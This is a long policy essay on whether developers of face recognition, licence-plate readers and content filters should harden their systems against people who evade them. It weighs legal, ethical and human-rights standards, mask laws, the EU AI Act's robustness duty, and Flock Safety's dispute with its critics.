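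The errors can be quite different with a fixed threshold. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) degraded computer-generated faces and searched for them in a database of 167 faces. As the images got worse, the software's errors were mostly misses. Its highest rate of false matches was about a twentieth of its highest rate of misses, although low contrast or too much brightness could still produce many false matches. The study didn't test masks or scarves, and a police database is far larger than the one used here.

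The danger of a weak system therefore depends on how the police search. When British police search a database of stored images, they get a list of the most similar faces, which a trained operator reviews, according to the UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025). A protester who has never been arrested may not be in that database, in which case every face on the list belongs to somebody else.

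A developer who wants to protect people with covered faces would do better to have the system return no name than let it guess badly. That would protect lookalikes as well as protesters, but it would also miss the 16 wanted people whom the hardened cameras found. Hardening with a high threshold seems the better choice if the list contains only people wanted for serious violence and an independent court controls it. If the authorities can add anyone they like, refusing to name covered faces is safer, provided they can't switch the refusal off. A limit that is only a setting gives little protection, as the British police chiefs showed when they reversed theirs after a month.

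## By what standard could a developer decide whose evasion is a threat?

Developers can't harden a camera against robbers in scarves without also hardening it against protesters in scarves. They can still choose which evasions to resist, and for which customers. Six standards could guide them: the local law, the legitimacy of the authority that someone is evading, the test that human rights law applies to limits on rights, the harm that the evasion does to others, the imbalance of power between watcher and watched, and whether the subjects had a say in the system. No single standard gives a sensible answer every time, but harm to others and the human rights test together come closest. Four invented people show why:

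- A protester wears a mask at a peaceful march in a democracy where masks are legal. The police there began scanning crowds without a public vote.
- A driver in a US town has put a pattern on her number plate that makes cameras misread it. People can still read the plate, but the pattern is illegal. The town's elected council approved the cameras at a public meeting.
- A vaccine opponent writes "swimmers" for vaccinated people so that a platform's filter will miss his false claims about vaccine deaths. His posts are legal but break the platform's rules.
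- A writer in a one-party state uses sound-alike characters in a post about corrupt police. The state bans such posts.

### Can developers simply follow the local law?

If developers used local law as their standard, they would treat an evasion as a threat whenever it was illegal where it happened. Anyone can look up the law, it applies whatever cause a person supports, and courts can correct mistakes in applying it. Engineers would not have to decide which protesters deserve help. They would harden their systems against the driver and the writer, but not against the other two.

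But this would put developers at the service of whoever makes the law, including the writer's censors. Scott's *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989) gives an older example. Country people in England had long taken game, fish and firewood from land that the gentry or the Crown claimed. In the 18th century, landowners' alarm about this led to the Black Act, which made it a capital offence merely to be caught in the woods in disguise. Lawmakers assumed that anyone in disguise was a poacher, much as an officer today may assume that anyone covering their face has something to hide.

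Laws can also contradict each other. *A Duty to Resist* (Delmas, 2018) begins with the Freedom Riders, black and white activists who rode buses together through the American South in 1961. The Supreme Court had prohibited segregation on interstate buses in 1946, but southern authorities kept enforcing their own segregation rules. In Jackson, Mississippi, police arrested nearly a hundred protesters under a new state law against breaching the peace. The local police would have told a developer that the riders were criminals, even though the Supreme Court's ruling implied that the police were defying the law.

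A platform that resisted only illegal evasion would also have to let spammers through, because much spam and abuse is legal.

### Is secret disobedience worse than open disobedience?

Philosophers have long argued about when people may break the law on principle. The best-known account is by John Rawls. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice*, he defines civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing a law or policy. Those who practise it act openly, give fair notice and accept the legal consequences. Their openness helps convince the majority that they are sincere and respect the law in general.

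The driver's pattern fails this test. It works only if the camera doesn't register her, and she gives no notice and hopes to avoid a penalty. If she acts from conviction, she is closer to what Rawls calls "conscientious evasion". His example is people who secretly broke laws on returning fugitive slaves, so he clearly didn't think that secrecy makes an act wrong. He also says that some kinds of resistance outside his definition are surely justified, though he doesn't discuss when.

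Rawls's theory doesn't cover the other three people. The protester and the vaccine opponent break no law, and the writer doesn't live in a nearly just democracy, the only kind of society the theory applies to. Rawls thinks opposing an unjust and corrupt system raises little difficulty, and he writes that if any means of doing so are justified, nonviolent ones are.

Even in a democracy, Rawls's demand for openness is controversial. Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* point out that police who know of a protest in advance can prevent it. Some philosophers accept secrecy if the person takes responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about US government surveillance. This exception wouldn't help the masked protester, because taking responsibility would reveal the identity she wore the mask to hide from the police.

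Candice Delmas, a philosopher at Northeastern University, defends some disobedience that is covert, evasive or offensive, which she calls "uncivil". Philosophers usually base the duty to obey the law on a duty to support just institutions, fairness to fellow citizens, a duty to rescue people in danger, or membership of a political community. Delmas argues that each of these also supports a duty to resist injustice, sometimes by breaking the law, even in a legitimate state. For example, the duty of rescue can justify secretly sheltering migrants in danger, since doing it openly would defeat the purpose.

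She sets limits on what people may do for a cause. In *All About Incivility* (2019), an interview in the student political review NUPR, she says that the cause must be worthwhile, that the means must be reasonably related to it, and that protecting people's lives and bodily integrity is always important.

Secrecy might still damage a cause by putting the public off. Delmas (2021), in *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society*, replies that the evidence for this is about violence, and that theorists have stretched it to cover secrecy. Anonymity didn't turn Americans against Deep Throat, the unnamed source in the Watergate scandal, for example. One informant can't show that secrecy never loses a movement support, but Delmas is right that nobody has shown that it usually does. A developer therefore shouldn't treat secrecy by itself as evidence of a threat.

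### Is the authority legitimate?

Hiding from a censor seems different from hiding from an honest court, even if the technique is the same, and a standard based on legitimacy explains why. According to Delmas, most theorists believe that people ought to obey a legitimate state and may disobey it only civilly, but owe an illegitimate state no obedience. A developer who adopted this view would refuse to help the writer's censors, but would harden systems for police who answer to an elected government.

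People disagree deeply about which states are legitimate. Delmas's book leaves open whether Western democracies are. In the interview with NUPR, she says that injustices such as police brutality and mass incarceration make it implausible to call American society just and legitimate. A developer who agreed with her might refuse to harden any system for American police, including one that could find a kidnapped child, while one who disagreed might harden all of them.

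Legitimacy is also too general a test, because a legitimate police force can use a camera illegitimately. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, reports that some American officers have used plate readers to stalk former partners, and that a Texas sheriff's office used them to track a woman who may have had an abortion. Conversely, police in a dictatorship may use a camera to catch a murderer. The test is also little help with platforms, which aren't governments.

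### The human rights test

Human rights law has a more precise test. Lawyers use it to decide whether a government may limit rights such as privacy and free expression, and it consists of four questions:

1. Legality: does a clear, public law allow the limit?
2. Legitimate aim: does the limit serve a purpose such as public safety or health?
3. Necessity: would something less intrusive achieve the same purpose?
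4. Proportionality: is the benefit large enough to justify the loss to everyone affected?

Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors of machine learning systems commit to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. They also want vendors to stop helping clients harden systems where rights are at risk, as when protesters are resisting face recognition by an authoritarian government. The four questions could help a vendor recognise such cases. If the surveillance fails the test, the vendor shouldn't treat people who evade it as a threat to resist.

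In the driver's case, suppose a law allows the cameras and their purpose is to find stolen cars. The cameras could check each plate against a list of stolen cars and immediately delete those that don't match, so storing everybody's journeys is not necessary for that purpose. The police might reply that they also need old records to solve crimes nobody had reported when the car drove past. Whether storing the records is justified would then depend on how much they help and how long the police keep them. An inaccurate system would also do less to justify the intrusion. Anderson cites a 2024 analysis by one Californian police department, which found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent, though one department's figure may not be typical.

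The advantage of this standard is that it applies to what the watcher does, whereas the local law may only penalise the person who hides. But judges who apply the test hear evidence from both sides, while a developer usually hears only from its customer. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use Flock, so the company could hardly judge every search. It could more realistically test the product's settings against the standard, such as how long the cameras keep records of cars nobody is looking for.

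### Does the evasion harm anyone else?

Most people would accept that a system should resist evasions that injure others. The fraudsters who fooled ID.me's face checks were trying to steal public money meant for unemployed people, while someone who blurs her own holiday photo takes nothing. A developer can also apply this standard without deciding whether a government is legitimate.

However, to measure the harm an evasion does, a developer has to estimate what all its likely users would do. A plate pattern that works for one considerate driver also works for anyone else who buys it, including someone who hits a cyclist and drives off. The developer also has to count the harm the system does, or it will conclude that any evasion that does even slight harm is a threat.

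Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum have examined these harms for obfuscation, which means hiding information by adding misleading data. For example, a program can hide a person's real web searches among fake ones. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the four charges they answer: dishonesty, waste, free riding and data pollution.

Brunton and Nissenbaum admit that obfuscation is a form of lying, but argue that a legitimate purpose, such as resisting coercion or exploitation, can help to justify it if the means are defensible too. They say fake searches are wasteful only if protecting privacy is a poor use of a search engine's capacity, and that the search company shouldn't be the only one to decide that. They see nothing wrong with free riding, which means benefiting from a system while others bear its costs, if the tool is freely available and people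 who don't use it are no worse off. They think data pollution matters when the public has a real interest in accurate records, such as those used in health research.

The reviewer thinks they overstate the need for obfuscation and understate its drawbacks. If the plate pattern makes a camera read another valid number, the camera records the journey under somebody else's plate, and police may stop an innocent driver, as they stopped Joel Feder. A pattern that prevents the camera from reading any number doesn't have this effect. Developers therefore have good reason to stop their software from guessing at a plate it can't read properly, even if they decide not to help it identify the driver.

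Masks and code words do not create false records in anyone else's name. Any harm the vaccine opponent does comes from his claims rather than from his use of the code word "swimmers".

### Power, and a say in the system

Evasion is often the only option for people who would suffer if they protested openly. Scott calls this "everyday resistance", a term that covers poaching, desertion and pretending to obey. In the Malaysian villages he studied, the authorities had taken control of an Islamic tithe, a tax of one tenth of the harvest. Farmers failed to register their land, under-reported their crops or handed over damp rice mixed with stones. A local sample suggested that the state received less than a fifth of what the law required, or under 2% of the harvest. The villagers held no demonstrations and sent no petitions. They got away with evading the tithe partly because the ruling party needed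 their votes.

A developer who followed Scott might refuse to strengthen systems that the powerful use against the weak. But the weaker party isn't always in the right. A burglar, for example, is weaker than the police. Scott also counts it as everyday resistance when landowners hide their property from a government that plans to redistribute land, because the state has more formal power than they do. *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, a later assessment of Scott's work, observes that principled motives don't matter much in his account.

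Scott does suggest a way to recognise a principled motive. Most of the villagers who evaded the official tithe still gave grain to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers, so they were not simply trying to keep it all. Likewise, a driver who hides from plate readers but pays every toll has a better claim to be acting on principle than one who uses the pattern to avoid tolls, though a camera can't detect the difference.

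He also distinguishes disguising the messenger from disguising the message. In England in the 1830s, farm labourers hid their identities when they came at night to demand the destruction of threshing machines, but their demand was clear. In folk tales about tricksters, the storyteller is known but the message is ambiguous, which makes the storyteller harder to punish. A masked protester resembles the labourers, and someone who posts coded criticism under their own name resembles the storyteller. If a censor's software decodes the post, the censor can arrest the author, whose name is already on it.

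The sixth standard is whether the people subject to a system had a say in it. If they could vote on it or opt out, they have less need to trick it. Albert and colleagues doubted that subjects would often get this chance, but local politics sometimes provides it. Langley, Flock's chief executive, tells critics to go to their city council. Anderson reports a count by the campaign group DeFlock, which found that at least 100 cities have switched off plate readers or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies.

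A vote doesn't settle everything, because a majority can approve cameras that mainly watch a minority, and someone driving through from the next town has no vote. Police can also exceed what a council approved. Some have used Flock data for immigration enforcement without the local government's consent. Still, the driver would have a stronger case if she had first complained to the council and been ignored. Rawls similarly expects people to try normal political appeals before civil disobedience, except in extreme cases.

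### How would the standards treat the four people?

"Harden" means that the developer should make its system resist the evasion.

| Standard | Masked protester | Driver with a plate pattern | Vaccine opponent | Writer avoiding a censor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local law | Leave alone: masks are legal | Harden: the pattern is illegal | Leave alone: his posts are legal | Harden: the state bans the post |
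| Legitimacy | Harden: the police answer to an elected government | Harden: so does the town's police force | No clear answer: a platform isn't a government | Leave alone: the censor answers to nobody |
| Human rights test | Leave alone: scanning a whole peaceful march is hard to justify | Depends on how long the police store journeys | Depends on whether a warning label would be enough | Leave alone: hiding corruption isn't a legitimate aim |
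| Harm to others | Leave alone: she harms nobody | Harden: the camera may record someone else's plate | Harden: readers may refuse a vaccine and fall ill | Leave alone: exposing corruption helps others |
| Imbalance of power | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone, unless he has a huge following | Leave alone |
| A say in the system | Leave alone: nobody voted on the scanning | Harden: the council voted in public | Leave alone: users didn't write the rules | Leave alone: the public had no vote |

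The standards agree most about the writer and the protester. Only one standard supports hardening the system against each of them, local law in the writer's case and legitimacy in the protester's. But these verdicts depend on the facts. Local law would also support hardening against the protester if the city banned masks, and so would the harm standard if marchers began attacking people.

They disagree about the driver because she breaks a law that her own representatives could change, but she faces a network that records where she goes. They also disagree about the vaccine opponent, because he is weak compared with the platform, but believing him may harm his readers.

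It makes more sense for a developer to begin with the harm the evasion does and the human rights test than just to count the rows. Together, those two standards cover what both sides do to other people. A count would often include the same fact twice, because people with little power usually have little say as well. If the first two standards leave the matter open, the developer can consider whether the subjects had a fair chance to object. Local law determines what the company may do, but a legal request isn't necessarily a good one.

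On this approach, the developer would refuse to help the writer's censor or to harden cameras for scanning peaceful marches. It would prevent its plate reader from recording the wrong number, but would help it read the driver's real number only if the police quickly deleted records of cars they weren't looking for. The platform would train its filter to recognize what "swimmers" means, then act against false claims that could make people ill but leave other criticism of vaccines alone.

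The developer still can't apply these verdicts one person at a time, so each verdict has to suit everyone likely to use the same evasion in the same place.

### Evading, blocking and destroying Flock cameras

The plate pattern is only one way of resisting Flock. Anderson describes Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, who walks to a busy street a few times a week with a yellow campaign sign taped to the end of a roof rake, a long pole for clearing snow. He holds the sign in front of a Flock camera and waves at passing cars. Other people have stolen the cameras, sawn them down, driven into them, painted them and shot at them. By August 2026, NPR had found local news reports of vandalism in at least 36 states. These reports don't show how many vandals had political motives.

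The driver's pattern is evasion, since it affects the record of one car while the camera still records everyone else. O'Rourke's sign is obstruction. While he stands there, the camera can't record any driver, including a thief in a stolen car or a neighbour who likes the cameras, but it works again when he leaves. Vandalism is destruction, since the damage lasts until somebody pays to repair it.

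O'Rourke comes closest to Rawls's idea of civil disobedience, because he acts openly, harms nobody physically and tries to persuade his neighbours. If blocking the camera is legal in Crystal, his action is ordinary protest rather than disobedience. The driver disrupts the system less than he does but fails Rawls's test because she acts in secret, so the most open resistance isn't always the least disruptive.

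Philosophers disagree about whether destroying property counts as violence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many say it does, some put it in a category of its own, and others accept minor damage that clearly relates to the protest, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. Painting over a camera lens and waiting for the police might fit that last description. Shooting at a roadside camera would not, because the bullet could hit a passer-by, and it would also fail Delmas's requirement to protect life.

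Langley says the vandals don't realise they are committing a felony. He is entitled to want his cameras protected, but the argument against destroying them doesn't show that Flock should harden its software against plate patterns. Better software can't see through O'Rourke's sign or repair a sawn pole, so hardening it affects only evasion, which does less damage than blocking or destroying a camera.

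It might even make the other two more common. Scott writes that open conflict is often a sign that quiet resistance is failing, although it can also mean that quiet resistance has worked so well that it has caused a crisis. If drivers couldn't avoid the cameras, a few more might saw them down. There is no evidence that this has happened with Flock, and the fact that 100 cities dropped their plate readers suggests that opponents have a better option than destroying cameras.

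### Does "dissident" just mean a rule-breaker one likes?

A developer who went by sympathy would be taking sides, since someone who defends a masked protester might use a harsher word for a masked opponent of the protester's cause. Kazansky (2021), in *What harms may come?*, reviews the research on resistance to surveillance and finds that scholars still debate what counts as resistance, and that the answer changes with context and with who holds power.

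Sincerity can't be the standard. Some members of the Ku Klux Klan were dissidents in the plain sense of the word, since they acted on political conviction and sometimes against the authorities. In her interview with NUPR, Delmas accepts that the Klan's terror was "principled" but calls it unjustified and abhorrent. Rawls makes a similar point with human sacrifice, which a state may forbid however sincerely people believe in it. Delmas also requires a worthwhile cause, but this doesn't solve the problem, because people disagree about which causes are worthwhile.

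A developer can check a standard by changing the cause and keeping all the other facts the same. If white supremacists march peacefully in masks, scanning the whole crowd is as hard to justify under the human rights test as it was in the first protester's case, so the developer should leave them alone too. If the masked marchers threaten people outside a synagogue, the police have a good reason to identify those who made the threats, and they would have the same reason if the marchers belonged to a movement the developer supported.

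The harm standard passes this check only if "harm" means something like injury, threats, fraud or illness. If it also covers spreading bad ideas, each side will find the other harmful. A vaccine supporter who used code words to recommend a dangerous overdose should get the same treatment as the vaccine opponent.

Legitimacy is a worse standard, since people tend to doubt the legitimacy of governments they oppose. The imbalance of power is also open to abuse, because nearly every movement can present itself as the underdog. But a developer can apply it fairly by judging power by the roles people play. A masked immigration officer has the power to arrest someone and a masked protester doesn't, whichever party is in government.

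A fair standard will protect some people the developer dislikes, and some who later turn out to be dangerous. That is a drawback, but a developer that protected only the causes it liked would give everyone else good reason to distrust its systems.

### What gives a company the right to judge?

Unlike a city council, Flock's engineers can't be voted out. A council that lawfully buys cameras to read plates is entitled to expect them to do so. If the company decides that some drivers deserve to escape, it substitutes its own politics for the council's. It might make a worse choice next time, for instance by weakening a system that protects people it dislikes. This is why Langley's advice to take complaints to the council is convincing.

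But hardening a system on request is also a judgement. If the council asked Flock to defeat the driver's pattern, Flock would have to assign engineers, collect pictures of patterned plates and train its software on them. By doing so, it would accept the council's view that the pattern is a threat. A company that agreed to help a censor decode sound-alikes would also be making a choice. Albert and colleagues found that most researchers in the field treat greater robustness as good regardless of context, which makes the choice easy to overlook.

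Companies already judge how their customers should use their products. Anderson reports that in August 2026 Flock shortened its recommended data storage period and began cutting off officers who appear to misuse the system. Few people would dispute its authority to stop an officer from stalking someone. Once a company accepts that responsibility, it can't dismiss every other question about misuse as a matter for the customer.

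This reply shows that companies can't avoid judging, but not that they judge well, and they have an obvious interest in pleasing their customers. Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary measures have struggled to prevent governments from abusing commercial spyware.

How a company acts on its judgement also matters. If it openly refuses to harden a system, the customer can go elsewhere and the public can criticise the decision. This is similar to what Rawls calls "conscientious refusal", in which a citizen disobeys an order with the authorities' knowledge. If the company instead promises a robust system and secretly leaves a weakness in it, it deceives its customer, and the people being watched are safe only until somebody finds the weakness. Secrecy can be justified for a protester who would otherwise face retaliation, but a company selling cameras in a democracy rarely has that justification.

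Open refusal works best when customers have several suppliers. If one company supplies most of a country's police, its refusal is close to a veto on public policy, and its agreement can expose people in thousands of towns. Legislatures and courts should then make the decision, provided the people under surveillance can influence them.

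## What does the law already decide?

Legislators have already decided some of these cases. Florida punishes drivers who hide their number plates from cameras, and several places punish protesters who hide their faces. The European Union has gone further and will require developers to make some systems hard to fool. Unlike this duty, a ban on evasion restricts the public but leaves developers free to decide what their software should resist.

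### A plate that people can read and cameras can't

Florida forbids drivers to put any material on or around a number plate that interferes with "the ability to record" its details. Before 1 October 2025, the rule already carried a basic fine of $60, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Offenses Involving Motor Vehicles* (2025). Since that date, breaking it knowingly has been a crime, as it was until 2010, according to the Florida Police Chiefs Association's *Navigating Floridas License Plate Visibility Statutes* (2025). Legislators also banned "license plate obscuring devices", such as a motor that flips the plate out of sight.

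| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Knowingly altering a plate, or adding material that interferes with reading or recording it | 60 days in jail and $500 |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | 60 days in jail and $500 |
| Making, selling or distributing one | One year in jail and $1,000 |
| Using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it | Five years in prison and $5,000 |

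Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* argues that the law covers Benn Jordan's pattern of dots, which people can read through but plate readers can't. The wording mostly supports this. The Florida Senate's *Unlawful to alter motor vehicle registration certificates, license plates, temporary license plates* (2025) gives the text of the older rule, which also forbids changing a plate's "original appearance" in any manner. Dots stuck on the plate would probably break that part of the rule even if every camera could read the plate.

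The case is less clear if the pattern is somewhere else on the car. If the software finds no plate and saves nothing, the pattern has interfered with recording. But if it saves a clear photo and only misreads the number, the driver could argue that the camera did record the plate. A seller could also argue that a sticker is not a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device", as the definition in the Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025) requires. Police say the law targets tinted covers and devices that completely hide plates, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *New Florida license plate law*. No court seems to have ruled on a pattern like Jordan's.

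A 2026 change to Florida law may have created a loophole. The Miami Herald's *DeSantis signs bill clarifying what license-plate frames can and can’t cover* reports that legislators passed the change because drivers were unsure which decorative frames were legal. The Florida Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 488* (2026) keeps the ban on interfering with recording, but makes it no offence to use a frame that doesn't obscure the visibility of the number or the registration sticker. The Decoder reports that Jordan has suggested putting the pattern on a plate holder that leaves the whole plate uncovered. A court would have to decide whether a number is still "visible" when people can see it but the software can't.

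Florida's law requires nothing of Flock, the company whose cameras Jordan wanted to fool. The company could train its software to read patterned plates or leave the problem to the police.

### Masks at protests

In October 2019 Hong Kong's government used a colonial-era emergency law to ban face coverings at public gatherings, including peaceful ones that the police had allowed. The maximum penalty was a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000. Defendants could plead a "reasonable excuse", such as work, religion or health. The High Court struck the ban down that November. The Court of Appeal restored it in April 2020, but only for unlawful or unauthorised gatherings. In December 2020, when the government was requiring people to wear masks in public because of Covid, the Court of Final Appeal upheld the ban for lawful gatherings too, partly because a peaceful gathering can turn violent.

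England and Wales have had a narrower offence since 29 June 2026. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence applies only in an area that a police officer ranked inspector or above has designated. The officer must reasonably believe that a protest is happening or may happen there, that it has involved or is likely to involve crime, and that a designation would help to prevent or control the crime. Anyone who conceals their identity in the designated area risks a month in prison and a £1,000 fine. A designation can last at most 48 hours according to the factsheet, but 24 according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide from the human rights group Liberty.

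The law accepts health, religion and work as reasons for covering one's face. Liberty warns that these defences may help people only after an arrest, so the police could still arrest a woman in a niqab. The law does not accept fear of a foreign government as a reason. In the January debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the barrister Lord Pannick asked why a protester could cite religion but not the risk that the regime in Iran might punish relatives there. The minister, Lord Hanson, replied, "We have drawn a line in the defences," and added that the police might see no need to designate a protest at the Iranian embassy.

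In March Pannick supported an amendment that would have allowed any reasonable excuse. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of the Metropolitan Police, objected that everybody would have an excuse and that officers could hardly judge excuses in a crowd. When another peer suggested leaving that to the courts, Hogan-Howe answered that the person would by then be in a cell. He called the Iranian example a good point but declined to give an opinion on it. The House of Lords rejected the amendment by 172 votes to 88, according to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

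Hogan-Howe's objection would be more convincing if Parliament had applied it consistently. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets someone who carries a flare at a protest plead a reasonable excuse. Once she produces enough evidence of one, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A masked protester, however, must prove one of the three listed reasons on the balance of probabilities. Even Hong Kong's ban, which was much broader and carried a heavier penalty, let people offer other excuses.

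*Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025) identified possible conflicts with the rights to free expression and assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights. Hanson told the Lords that the clauses complied with the convention. No court seems to have ruled on the new offence yet.

In the United States, mask laws vary by state and sometimes by county. In *Ghafari v. Municipal Court* (1978), a California court considered a case much like Pannick's example. Protesters had worn masks outside the Iranian consulate in San Francisco because they feared reprisals from the Shah's government, and the court struck down the state's mask law. Other courts have upheld mask laws in cases brought by the Ku Klux Klan or its members. Georgia's Supreme Court upheld that state's law in 1990, but limited it to people who intend to hide their identity and know, or should know,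 that this will make others reasonably fear intimidation or violence. New York State repealed its mask law during the pandemic, but Nassau County, just outside New York City, adopted its own in 2024, with exemptions for health and religion.

Georgia's mask law comes closest to the harm standard because whether it applies depends on the mask's effect on other people. It would protect both a frightened exile and a woman who dislikes cameras, as long as neither threatens anyone.

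A mask ban can also make hardening unnecessary. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, Lord Marks, a Liberal Democrat, argued that the British clause could only be meant to enable live facial recognition. The government's stated reason is that people remove a mask when an officer tells them to and put it back on elsewhere. Whatever the purpose, an ordinary recogniser can identify marchers whose faces are bare, so police in a designated area have less need for software that can identify people with scarves over their faces.

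### When must a developer harden a system?

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to make "high-risk" systems resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against poisoned training data and "adversarial examples", inputs designed to make a model err. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

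The high-risk category includes systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. If the police may lawfully use such a system, its developer will have to harden it against the people it watches. Article 5 limits how often this can happen by banning some uses altogether:

| Use of face recognition | Status under the AI Act | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|---|
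| Police scan a march live for anyone on a general watchlist | Banned | No, because the use is illegal |
| Police search live for a missing person, a suspect in a listed serious crime or the source of an imminent threat to life | Allowed if national law permits it, normally with prior approval from a court or independent authority | Yes |
| Police search stored footage for a suspect | Allowed, in most cases with approval | Yes |
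| A phone or website checks that a user is who she says she is | Allowed | Not under the heading for biometric systems |

The last row is odd because the duty applies to cameras that watch the public, where hardening is much more controversial than in face checks. Most people would agree that a face check should resist a fraudster in a mask, as in the attacks on ID.me, but the Act doesn't treat such a check as high-risk unless another of its categories covers it. Plate readers probably fall outside the biometric rules because a number plate isn't part of a person's body.

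Article 5 also bans building face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The ban protects people who have never heard of cloaking tools, and a company can't get round it by installing better software. But it depends on regulators finding out about the scraping and acting on it.

The bans have applied since February 2025, but the hardening duty, originally due in August 2026, has not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as biometrics and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports both dates. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already used comply,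 so some police cameras may not have to meet Article 15 for years.

### Does Article 15 cover a scarf?

A printed pattern designed to confuse a recogniser fits the Act's description of an adversarial example. A scarf is harder to classify. A woman who wears one against the cold isn't trying to make the software fail, but if she wears it to avoid the camera, she is an unauthorised third party trying to affect the output. Hardening the software would expose her in both cases.

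The developer does have some choice. Article 15 requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, and compliance with the Act depends partly on a system's intended purpose. A developer could write in the instructions that its recogniser isn't meant to name people whose faces are covered. The duty to resist manipulation would then mean preventing anyone from tricking the system into naming them. The Act also requires developers to manage risks to fundamental rights, which gives them a reason to design the system this way.

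A regulator could reply that a police face recognition system isn't robust enough to find a kidnapper if a scarf can defeat it. That argument is strong for the live searches the Act allows, since each has a serious purpose and normally needs approval. Courts can't settle the point until the duty applies. But the Act doesn't clearly require developers to identify everyone who covers their face, so a developer who says it does is still making their own choice.

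### The legal risk for outside testers

Outside researchers can attack a system to check whether it is as robust or fair as its owner says, but doing so may break the law. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Kumar, Penney, Schneier and Albert examined the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. The Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who exceed the access they have. Courts disagreed about what exceeding access meant, so the same act of membership inference, model inversion or poisoning could be legal in one part of the country and illegal in another.

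The paper predicted that the Supreme Court would read the law narrowly, and the Court did so in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. The ruling helps a researcher who sends ordinary queries to a lender's public model to look for bias. But it also makes it hard for prosecutors to use this law against an officer who searches plate records to stalk a former partner.

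The Court left open whether a company's terms of use could ever make access unauthorised. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account, and a later administration can withdraw it.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates a separate risk by forbidding people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Officials consider exemptions every three years, and one covers good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs. The Copyright Office recommended against it, reasoning that the obstacles the researchers described came mainly from companies' control over accounts and services, and officials refused the exemption. Someone who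 unlocks her own camera's software to look for a security flaw may therefore have better protection than someone who does so to test whether it misidentifies black people more often.

Hacking law matters less to someone who walks past a camera in a patterned shirt, since she doesn't log in to anything. Testing a device that obscures a license plate is riskier. Florida punishes mere possession of one, and the text of the law has no exception for research. A tester who bought one to find out whether it worked could go to jail for up to 60 days, even if she never put it on a car.

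### What if countries' laws conflict?

Suppose a company sells the same face recogniser to police in London, Hong Kong and an EU country, and its engineers are deciding whether to train it to recognise people wearing scarves. British law sometimes punishes the person wearing the scarf, and Hong Kong's ban does so more broadly, but neither regulates how the company trains its software. Only the EU's AI Act covers training, and it gives the company a reason to make the software harder to evade, although it restricts police use of live face recognition far more than British or Hong Kong law does.

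These laws differ, but the company can obey all of them by hardening either every version or only the one it sells in the EU. Conflicts in which one country requires what another forbids seem to be much rarer, and a company can usually avoid them by selling separate versions or leaving a market. For example, China's standard for generative AI requires chatbots to refuse certain political questions, but a company can follow it in China and still sell a chatbot elsewhere that answers them.

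Following the law therefore rules out some products in some places, but the company still decides where to sell and whether everyone should get the hardened version. The cheapest choice is usually to train one model and sell it everywhere, but the AI Act's limits on police use don't apply to police outside the EU. Police in the EU would need a lawful purpose, and usually approval, before searching a crowd with the model. A force elsewhere could run the same model on a peaceful march, and it would recognise people in scarves because it was made robust to comply with European law. EU export rules can require a licence for surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression, but they don't cover every sale and can't be used to recall a model that a customer already has.

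## What have developers done, and what can they do?

Developers' best-known decisions about surveillance concern who may buy a system or search its records. The best-documented case is Flock Safety, whose license-plate reader records police can search in 49 US states. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, first treated some critics as enemies and later adopted some of their demands. No company seems to have publicly refused to make a surveillance system harder to fool.

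### Flock and its critics

Will Freeman runs DeFlock, a volunteer project whose users map the cameras. Matz (2025), a lawyer for Flock, sent him a cease-and-desist letter on 30 January 2025. EFF (2025) replied on his behalf that the letter's trademark and false-advertising claims were groundless because the site was non-commercial and criticised Flock. Freeman kept the map online.

Later that year Langley told Forbes that DeFlock was a "terroristic organization". In an opinion piece, *The CEO behind America's AI camera network calls transparency activists 'terroristic'*, Lauren Fix recounts that he contrasted it with EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which use the courts, and said that DeFlock's "primary motivation is chaos". Flock argues that criminals could use the map to avoid the cameras. A burglar could, but so could a woman who doesn't want the police to know which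 clinic she visits, and residents need the same information to argue about the cameras at a council meeting. Map-makers and litigants also overlap, since Freeman is suing the police in Boulder, Colorado, for records of when Flock cameras photographed his own car.

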